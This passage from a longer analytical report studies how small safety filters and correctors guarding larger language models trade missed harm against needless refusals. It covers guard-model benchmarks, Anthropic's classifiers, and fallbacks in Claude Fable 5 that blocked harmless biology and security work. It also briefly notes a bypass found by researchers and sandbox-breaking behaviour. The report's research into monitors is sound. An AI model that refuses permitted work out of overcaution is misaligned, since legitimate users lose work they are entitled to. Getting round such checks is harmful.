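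A corrector can also make an answer longer while removing useful detail. When a user was proud of having built a shelf from odd parts, Llama2-70B-Chat replied with congratulations and an offer to help with concerns "such as stability or durability". The 13B corrector copied the congratulations word for word but dropped the mention of stability and durability, which was the only hint that the shelf might need checking. It instead assured the user, without any basis, that the shelf would be sturdy, and added a rambling sentence about support and lending an ear.

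In another example, a user wanted a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 offered the line "You certainly have an interesting perspective" and a reminder to be kind. The 7B corrector deleted the line and kept the reminder, leaving only advice that the user hadn't asked for. The deleted suggestion was mild, though some developers would still want it removed.

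Ji and colleagues chose these examples, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. People and GPT-4 mostly preferred the corrected answers, which suggests that serious damage was not typical. But a judge comparing two answers as a whole can easily miss a dropped caveat.

Stream Aligner's results show that a corrector can add too much text. A 2-billion-parameter model corrected answers from Llama2-70B-Chat, and GPT-4 compared the corrected answers with the originals for helpfulness. The corrected answers' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 76 percentage points after three rounds of correction, but by only 10 after ten rounds. Lou and colleagues attribute the decline to the answers becoming too wordy.

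Welleck and colleagues come closer to measuring content. In one task, a small GPT-2 model had to describe a restaurant and include every item from a list of facts. Correction raised its coverage of the required items from 91.5% to 98.8%, and human raters found no loss of fluency. The value function had rewarded this coverage during training. A corrector can preserve and even add detail when its training rewards detail, but Aligner's editing instructions didn't reward it.

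Correcting texts to remove toxic language made them slightly less varied. Among 25 continuations of the same prompt, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.80, and the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.83. The generator and corrector were the same size in this experiment, so the loss of variety came from the correction rather than a capability gap.

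## How often do small safety filters stop harmless requests?

A filter can withhold a whole answer, but it can't drop a caveat or spoil a calculation as a corrector can. Published rates of needless refusal range from about 0.05% of ordinary traffic to about 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. Filter size explains only part of that variation. The rules a filter enforces, the threshold its developer sets and the requests it receives seem to matter more.

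### Scores and thresholds

A typical filter scores each text, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to be harmful, and the system stops any text that scores above a threshold. The parent's question about a bottle of antibiotic might score 0.1, and a request for a nerve gas recipe 0.98. "How much of this would be dangerous for a child?" might score 0.6, and it could come from a worried parent or from someone who means harm. Both would get the same score, so no threshold can stop one and pass the other. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

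*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic filter that updates its score after every token the generator writes and ends the answer as soon as one score passes the threshold. A long harmless answer gives the filter many chances to raise a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that reduces this risk by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to end an answer.

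Developers can also decide first how many false positives they will accept. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their request filter and answer filter, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits. One limit let false positives rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Under limits like these, a weak filter misses more harmful requests than a strong one, rather than stopping more harmless ones. When the researchers trained filters from models of five sizes, the larger filters caught more attacks at the same false positive limits.

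### What the rates mean in a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful. The table shows invented rates for one filter at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 980 | 49,950 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 |
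| High | 60% | 0.05% | 600 | 500 |

At the medium threshold, the filter passes 99% of harmless requests, yet 11 of every 12 requests it stops are harmless. There are 999 times as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so even a small error rate among them produces a large number. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter catches and u the false positive rate, then

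share of stopped requests that are harmful = πt / (πt + (1 − π)u).

If 0.1% of requests are harmful and a filter stops 90% of them, it will stop more harmful requests than harmless ones only if it stops fewer than about 0.09% of harmless requests.

Raising the filter's threshold from low to medium lets through 80 more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. Raising it from medium to high lets through only about 32 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. A developer might accept both changes in a filter for mild insults but reject both in a filter for weapon recipes.

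### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Researchers often measure needless refusals with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as those in the widely used XSTest and OR-Bench sets. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user wanting to "kill" a computer process. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) rewords ordinary instructions to sound dangerous, such as a request for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination". A filter that reacts to single words will flag such prompts, but taking the whole sentence into account should prevent this.

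Good filters now wrongly flag few of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Arbiter, the filter presented in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework*, writes out the most innocent and the most harmful reading of a request and then compares them. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) flagged none, but let through about 41% of the harmful prompts that XSTest includes for comparison.

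Rates on these sets are usually far above everyday rates, because every prompt in them is a hard case. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports both kinds of test for a detector called ReFuse. The protected model refused 0.74% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, but 15.56% of the harmless XSTest prompts. If one in 200 harmless requests were as alarming as those in XSTest, and the rest resembled the ordinary questions, the overall rate would be

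0.005 × 15.56% + 0.995 × 0.74% ≈ 0.81%.

The model refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts without ReFuse and 15.56% with it, so ReFuse added 3.3 points. A filter's needless refusals harm the user only when the generator would have answered.

But the higher figure may be a better estimate of how often filters stop harmless requests from toxicologists, crime novelists and nurses, who regularly write sentences like those in XSTest.

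### Eighteen filters on requests, reasoning and answers

Many current generators write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and a system may filter that too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, language models trained as filters, that ranged from 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. The test has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts cover nine categories, from extremism to careless financial advice, and the harmless ones come from WildChat. The 5,000 reasoning traces and answers came from two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and from versions of both that researchers had edited to stop them refusing. Three larger models voted on whether each text was safe.

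The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. The table gives this score for ten of the 18 models. The last row shows the approximate score of a filter that blocks everything, calculated from the share of harmful texts in each part of the test.

| Guard model | Parameters | Requests | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
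|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 83.5% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85.5% | 71.8% | 81.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.2% | 76.6% | 81.7% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8B | 70.5% | 63.7% | 63.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
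| Llama Guard 1 | 7B | 39.9% | 24.3% | 34.7% |
| Blocks everything | – | 70% | 63% | 62% |

On reasoning traces, six of the 18 models scored below the filter that blocks everything. Of these six, Llama Guard 1 and WildGuard missed harmful text far more often than they wrongly flagged safe text. Llama Guard 2 and both sizes of ShieldGemma did the reverse, and Wu and colleagues judge that these models block so much safe content that they lose much of their practical value.

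PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on requests, missing 9.58% of the harmful ones and flagging 9.11% of the harmless ones. About half the requests in the test were harmful, so 92% of those it flagged were harmful. In the service with a million requests, the same error rates would stop about 900 harmful requests and 91,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the stopped requests would be harmful. Few developers could use the filter in such a service without changing its threshold or narrowing what it looks for.

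Some of these false positives come from disagreements about what counts as harmful. OpenAI's guard model, for example, flagged a harmless question about investment products as a request for unqualified financial advice. A filter that covers nine broad categories has many more borderline cases like this than one that covers only chemical weapons.

Filters score worse on reasoning traces than on other text. The 18 models' average F1 was 75.8% on requests, 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on traces, and 14 of them scored in that order. A small part of the gap between requests and traces arises because F1 falls when a smaller share of the texts is harmful, even if the filter's error rates stay the same.

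The increase in needless refusals may also be small. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best model on traces, wrongly flagged 15.8% of the harmless traces and 14.8% of the harmless answers. It missed 13.7% of the harmful traces and 10.6% of the harmful answers, so misses rose more than false alarms from answers to traces. Most guard models were trained on requests and final answers, with little reasoning, so the length of the traces isn't necessarily what caused the extra errors. A trace can also discuss a harmful plan in detail before the model refuses, which makes it harder to label.

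Size mattered less on requests than on longer text. YuFeng-XGuard's two versions were level on requests but almost eight points apart on traces, and PolyGuard's gap grew from about eight points on requests to 17 on traces. Training data can matter as much as size. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that Arbiter scored 89.1% on one test of harmful requests after training on data from the same source as the test, and 73.4% after training on ToxicChat. Another filter, GuardReasoner, gained only 1.5 points on that test when it grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

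### Is there a free lunch?

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that no filter can keep all three of the following costs low at once. Residual risk is the probability that harmful text gets through. Utility loss is the average drop in the value of the answer,

E[U(y) − U(y′)],

where y is the generator's answer, y′ is what the user receives, and U scores how useful each is. Usability loss covers the false positive rate and the extra waiting time. For a filter that only passes or stops text, utility loss and false positives overlap heavily. If a harmless answer is worth 1 and a stopped one 0, the utility loss on harmless requests is simply the false positive rate.

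They compared commercial services, small classifiers and general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. They reported F1 scores and delays, but no usefulness scores. An F1 score can be converted to an error rate if every prompt in the set belongs to the same class. If the filter labels a share r of those prompts correctly, F1 = 2r / (1 + r), so r = F1 / (2 − F1). The table uses this conversion for PHTest, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests. The percentages are estimates because either set may contain a few prompts from the other class.

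| Filter | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Harmful prompts caught | Delay on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 9% | 0.07 s |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 47% | 1.5 s |
| Vijil's small classifier | 27% | 80% | 0.08 s |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 5% | 69% | 1.0 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 7% | 83% | 1.3 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short instructions | 7% | 64% | 0.6 s |
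| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed instructions | 8% | 76% | 0.4 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 81% | 1.8 s |
| Mistral Large, detailed instructions | 21% | 87% | 1.8 s |
| Mistral Large, step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 73% | 8.9 s |

The first three rows fit the argument well. Azure's service flagged none of the harmless prompts but stopped almost none of the harmful ones. Vijil's classifier was as fast and caught most of the harmful prompts, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

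Other rows suggest that a better design can catch more harmful requests without blocking many more harmless ones. Detailed instructions raised GPT-4o's catch rate by 14 points and its false positive rate by about two. Mistral Large got worse on both measures, and five times slower, when it had to reason step by step. Moving a single filter's threshold always trades one kind of error for the other, but one filter can still be better than another on every measure. It is more convincing to claim that every filter in the comparison had at least some missed harmful requests, false positives or delay.

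The models in the test date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they rate as balanced.

### Anthropic's low rates

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best evidence that a small filter can protect a larger model while stopping very few harmless requests. They are trained on examples that a language model writes from a constitution, a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The chemical weapons version permits explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues say the permitted categories are essential for avoiding needless refusals.

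In the first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters built from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations) and increased compute use by 23.7%. The company's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the rise in refusals wasn't statistically significant. With a different set of rules (a "constitution"), the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic, so the choice of rules alone can multiply needless refusals.

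The later version starts with a probe that takes little compute, like the one in Claude Opus 5. The probe doesn't refuse anything itself but passes suspicious exchanges to a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges, but the system flagged only 0.05% of queries, so more than 99% of what the probe sent on was not refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to compute.

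The company describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the first is an increase per conversation and the second is a share of queries. A conversation with ten queries gives the filter ten chances to make a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues also report refusal rates for a rebuilt version of the older design and for the steps in between.

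| Design | Queries refused | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate filters for request and answer | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe first, then probe and filter together | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this comparison, needless refusals fell by about a third at most, while cost fell much more. The final design refused slightly more queries than the two before it. Anthropic measured all these figures itself.

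The 0.05% also includes any harmful queries that the system rightly flagged, so the false positive rate is slightly lower. Yet most of the flagged queries may be harmless. If one query in a thousand were harmful, a system that catches 90% of harmful queries would flag at least 900 in a million, so a system that flags only 500 must be receiving fewer harmful queries than that. If ten queries in a million were harmful, nine of the 500 flagged queries would be harmful and 491 harmless. Those 491 are a negligible share of all queries, but if they all came from chemists who sent 10,000 of the million, almost 5% of the chemists' queries would be blocked.

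### Does a stronger generator cause more needless refusals?

If a filter reads only the request, replacing the generator with a better model does not change the filter's false positive rate on a fixed set of requests. The rate could still rise in practice, because people may ask a better model harder questions. Developers may also broaden the filter's rules when the model could do more damage, as Anthropic did in biology for Claude Fable 5.

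Filters do seem to wrongly flag harmless questions more often when the questions are harder. Sharma and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and about 26% on those from GPQA, a graduate-level one. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes. These results are the clearest sign that small filters have difficulty telling advanced but harmless science from dangerous science. They don't show that a better generator causes more false positives, because the difficulty may come from the questions themselves.

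The results of a filter that reads the answer depend on which model wrote it. A stronger model may answer the same harmless request in more technical detail, and a small filter may lack the knowledge to classify that detail as safe. A better answer could also cause fewer false alarms if it makes its harmless purpose clearer. In *Beyond the Prompt*, a classifier based on the request added no refusals on XSTest, while one based on the response added a considerable number. This suggests that filtering answers causes more false alarms than filtering requests, but the comparison doesn't vary the generator's strength.

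In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five filters the answers of eight generators and measured how often a filter changed its verdict when harmless encyclopedia passages appeared alongside the request. The rate varied with the generator, but not consistently across filters. Gemma-7B's answers produced the fewest changes in two filters and the most in another. These were answers to harmful requests, and a changed verdict isn't the same as a false positive, so the result shows only that a filter's behavior can depend on which model wrote the answer.

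Adding text to a prompt can also reduce needless refusals. She and colleagues added the passages to 1,569 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. The filters changed about 14% of their verdicts on the requests, and about two thirds of those changes corrected a mistake, so false positives fell overall. The passages seem to have pushed verdicts toward "safe", since they also made the filters miss more harmful requests. The filter with the most parameters, GPT-oss-120B, had one of the two highest false positive rates on the harmless prompts.

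Probes are the filters most directly linked to the generator, because they read its activations. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* describes a harmless request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused the request, and a monitor that read the model's activations just after the request also flagged it. Llama-3-8B answered the same request, and the monitor did not flag it at that point. A generator that is better at recognising harmless requests might therefore make its own probe more accurate. That alone would not remove the problem in specialist fields, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

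## What did users lose when a deployed filter handed requests to a weaker model?

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented product in which a filter hands requests to a weaker model. Most of its users probably lost little, because the filters didn't affect most of their work. Professional biologists lost nearly all access to the stronger model for their research, and computer security workers lost a large part of their access. It is harder to establish how much worse their answers became, because only selected organisations can use the same model with fewer filters.

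### From launch to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Small classifiers screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Cunningham and colleagues reported a much lower rate, 0.05% of queries, for an earlier filter that covered far fewer topics.

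On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

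Those extra blocks may have added little protection. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can already do what the new classifier blocks, although Opus has its own safeguards.

Later updates made the filters less strict.

| Date | Change | Effect in Anthropic's own testing |
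|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, which may search for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (cybersecurity 60%, biology 40%) |

The August figure comes from an Anthropic announcement, the September figure from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and the November figures from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the reductions compound, biology fallbacks are now at about 9% of their level at launch, and cybersecurity fallbacks are at about 16% of their level in August. These are rough estimates, since Anthropic measured the changes on different products and at different times.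 It follows from the November figures that cybersecurity caused about three quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1, because cuts of 60% and 40% average out to 55% at that mix.

Part of the 60% drop in blocks came from a rule change in September, when Anthropic began to allow vulnerability searches that it had blocked on purpose. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the filter became more accurate.

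Outside figures suggest a drop of about that size. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, besthub.dev's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports a diverted share of about 20.9% for Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI later counted 23 diversions in 267 tasks for Fable 5.1, or 8.6%, which is 59% lower. The first figure comes from a secondary report, and the two test runs may have differed in other ways.

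### One flagged request can affect a whole conversation

In Anthropic's apps, the Opus model that answers a flagged request also answers everything after it, unless the user switches back. Even then, Anthropic warns, the filter can react again as long as the original request remains in the conversation. The share of answers that came from Opus therefore can't be worked out from the launch figure of under 5% of sessions, because a session flagged only at its last request lost one Fable answer, while one flagged at its first may have lost them all.

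Users can also trigger a filter without typing anything unusual, because it checks everything the model reads, including files and search results. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report might get one from a weaker model because a single paragraph on page 40 triggered the filter.

Developers who use Fable through the API get a refusal by default and have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters stop before the model writes anything, including those in biology. It says this discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that it charges only in the categories where its filters have the lowest false positive rates. Cybersecurity isn't one of those categories, so the cybersecurity filter presumably has a higher false positive rate.

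### Refusals cost far more than fallbacks

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes two ways independent testers scored flagged questions, which Fable 5 never answered. Some let Opus 4.8 answer them and counted its answers, which fairly reflects what an app user receives. Others counted every flagged question as a failure, which is what a developer without a fallback would experience.

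Vals AI reported that Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap of almost 38 points is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable's place, or p × w in the fallback formula. It does not measure the capability that users lost to the weaker model, which is p(s − w) and cannot be calculated because s, Fable's own accuracy on the diverted questions, is unknown.

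Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus scored 92.42% on what appears to be the same test, which allows a rough estimate of the loss. If Opus was equally accurate on the diverted questions, the filters diverted about 41% of the test, and Fable 5 got almost 94% of the remaining questions right. If Fable had done as well on the diverted questions, its total would have been about half a point higher. On these questions, then, users lost almost nothing from the fallback, though app developers lost a great deal when they got a refusal instead.

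That result depends on how well Opus 4.8 did on GPQA. The gap between the models can be much larger on longer scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on research tasks done on a computer, Anthropic measured 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5, which now takes over flagged biology requests. A biologist who loses little when the filter intervenes on a multiple-choice question may therefore lose most of the result when it intervenes on a long analysis.

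The table shows the two kinds of score for Anthropic's models. The last column is the number of points that the fallback model contributed.

| Model | Test | With fallback | Fallbacks counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |
| Fable 5 | Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
| Fable 5.1 | Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.02 |
| Fable 5.1 | Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | 0.96 |
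| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |
| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 |

The scores for Fable 5.1 come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and those for Fable 5 come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms the GPQA score with fallback and gives an index score of 75.15%. The tests in the index seem to have changed between June and September, so Fable 5.1's lower index score doesn't mean that the newer model is worse.

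Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, which combines several tests of useful work, barely moved because few of its tasks touched a filtered subject. A company choosing a model for biology would have learned almost nothing from that score.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its own index, mostly on scientific questions. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, since ordinary users ask fewer advanced science questions than these tests contain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the filters diverted 9% of tasks. Fable 5 still scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. If Fable would have led Opus by a similar margin on the diverted questions, the diversion lowered its score by about 0.7 points. Artificial Analysis tested the model before its release, so the public version's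 filters may differ slightly.

Fallbacks can also make it unclear which model a score measures. Fable 5's filters diverted every task in ProgramBench, a programming test, so any ProgramBench score listed for Fable 5 with fallback measures the replacement model. In Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

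### Were the diverted tasks harder?

Tasks the filters diverted had lower success rates than tasks Fable did alone. The weaker model may be the reason, but the filters may also have diverted harder tasks. Vals AI's percentages and task counts can be used to calculate the success rate in each group for Fable 5.1.

| Test | Fable 5.1 alone | With help from a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |
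| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

On SRE Bench, the filters intervened in almost three quarters of the tasks. If those tasks were as hard as the rest, Fable 5.1 would have solved about 81 of them without the filters instead of 32, and its total score would have been about 42% instead of 22.9%. If they were so hard that Fable would have solved only 32 anyway, the filters did not lower its score. The published scores are consistent with any loss between these two. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the loss was at most about 1.5 points if the diverted tasks were no easier than the others.

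A model without these filters can help show whether the diverted tasks were simply harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with results that a program can check. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did entirely by itself, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% in the comparison on the untouched tasks and 24.0% in the comparison on all tasks. If those figures cover the same two sets of tasks, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the diverted tasks than on the others, so they were probably not harder. Fable 5's drop of about five points would then be mostly due to the handoff to a weaker model.

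How much that loss mattered overall depends on the share of diverted tasks, and here the published figures don't agree. The testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Its combined pass rate was 22.0%. If every task counted equally, a mixture of 22.8% and 17.6% would reach 22.0% only if about 15% of the tasks were in the diverted group:

(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 0.15.

With 35% diverted, the combined rate would have been 21.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference. The 35% may include tasks the testers left out of the combined score, or the tasks may have had different weights. If the diverted tasks were as easy as the others, the overall loss was 0.8 points with the smaller share and 1.8 points with the larger share.

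In some tasks, Fable 5 started the work and Opus 4.8 took over after a filter triggered, so the 17.6% doesn't measure Opus working alone, either. Opus may have benefited from the earlier work or struggled to continue it. Opus alone passed 15.8% in the comparison on the untouched tasks.

### The same model with fewer filters

Comparing Fable with Mythos on the same test avoids the problem of unequal tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the latest versions still share one underlying model.

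Anthropic has published two such comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The 5.1-point difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the clearest available measure of how much performance was lost to a deployed filter with a fallback. The filters must have intervened in at least one task in 20 to produce that difference, and probably more, since Opus 4.8 would have solved some of the flagged tasks.

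The second difference is too small to mean much, since Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for an earlier run of Terminal-Bench-Science. The two pairs also come from different tests, so they don't show that the filters lowered scores less in November than in September. Mythos still has some filters, and a version with none might have scored higher on both tests.

Anthropic's scoring rule can overstate how much the filters hurt results for app users. In AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on every task in which its filters intervened. Fable 5 scored 17.1%, while Opus 5, a newer but cheaper model, scored 26.9%. Some of that gap may come from the zeros and some from Opus 5 being better at this kind of work. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks received a zero, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

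### Biologists lost the most

At launch, Fable 5 diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. After the August update, it answered most everyday health and study questions itself but continued to divert those on virology, toxicology, molecular design and other fields that Anthropic considers dual-use. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

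Tests by LatchBio, a biology software company, support that description. On the day Fable 5.1 came out, the company reported results from 10,552 runs on its own biological tasks. The filters stopped every long task and let through only 7 of the 100 tasks in a therapeutics test. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on how viruses evade immunity or how bacteria resist drugs, as Anthropic intended. But it also refused some human genome analyses that posed no obvious danger, such as assessing how a person's variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused questions about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

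Most refusals outside the biosecurity tests came after the model had begun to work. In the median case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file in a format biologists use for single-cell measurements, so the filter may have reacted to the data rather than the request. A refusal partway through wastes the model's work unless the developer has set up a fallback to continue it.

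The software around the model also made a large difference to how often the filters stopped a run. LatchBio ran the same tasks through Claude Code and through Pi, another program that lets a model use a computer. On one test of spatial biology, the filters stopped 49.3% of runs in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. The tasks were equally dangerous in both programs, so this difference of about a third of runs was unrelated to what the user wanted. At least some of the filters' decisions must have been wrong, but it isn't clear whether they were too strict in Pi or too lenient in Claude Code.

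LatchBio found several cases in which Fable 5.1 reasoned better than Opus 5 when the filters allowed it to answer. In one, several tools had returned different counts of deletions in a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only deletions that at least two tools had found, while Opus 5 added up everything and greatly overcounted. Biologists whose requests go to Opus 5 might not get the benefit of this kind of judgment. But LatchBio couldn't measure the average loss, because Fable 5.1 answered too few of the tasks, and those it answered differed in difficulty from the rest.

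### Why Anthropic accepted the loss

Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It had found that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and it feared that the same skills would help someone develop a weapon. Building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose to launch with a broad one and narrow it later.

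For cybersecurity, the company set a wider safety margin than for any of its previous models. It also blocked ambiguous requests, such as searches for vulnerabilities that could help either an attacker or a defender. The margin allows for the filter's errors. If someone disguises a dangerous request well enough to shift the filter's judgment slightly, the filter will probably still catch it. But it also catches harmless requests from people whose work most resembles dangerous work.

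The broad filter left biologists not much worse off than a delay would have. They received answers from Opus 4.8, the model they would have used anyway if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, and everyone else gained a better model. But biologists also had their work interrupted and paid for some blocked requests. They lost much more compared with an unfiltered Fable 5, but Anthropic considered that version too dangerous to release.

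Anthropic could also have given vetted biologists access to the unfiltered model from the first day. Instead, at launch it promised a programme for some biomedical researchers "in the coming weeks". On September 1 it reported that it had enrolled the first participants and expected to open enrolment soon. For most of the summer, many researchers with legitimate work had no way around the filter. Anthropic may not have been able to move much faster, because checking researchers' identities takes time and it was setting up the programme with the US government.

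### How much of the loss was intended?

The August update gives some idea of how much the broad filter affected users who posed no danger. If biology fallbacks fell by 85%, about 85 of every 100 biology requests that the old filter diverted now go to Fable. Anthropic evidently no longer thinks blocking them is necessary, and by that standard most of the early loss in biology did nothing for safety. The remaining 15 include dual-use research that the company still blocks on purpose and an unknown number of mistakes.

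Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, it described the same improvement as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the later description is correct, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%, and more of the early loss was intended.

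Anthropic's cybersecurity figures are even harder to divide into correct and mistaken blocks. The company describes the September change both as 60% fewer false positives and as 60% fewer interventions, but these aren't equivalent, because interventions include correct blocks as well as mistakes. Searches for vulnerabilities are also newly permitted, so blocking the same request counted as correct in August and would count as a false positive in September.

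Benchmarks can't separate the two kinds of loss either. Nobody who runs a benchmark is planning an attack, so every block there is a loss that prevents no harm, even though blocking the same question from a different person might be justified. To estimate the unintended share, an outsider would need a sample of real blocked requests, with a judgment of whether each block was warranted. Anthropic hasn't published such a sample.

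It is also unclear how much users lost, because Anthropic reports how often its filters intervene but not how much worse the replacement answers are. A fallback to Opus on "What is protein?" and one on a two-day genome analysis each count as one intervention. If the August update mostly removed fallbacks on easy questions, users may have recovered much less than 85% of the lost value.

### Fallbacks in other Claude models

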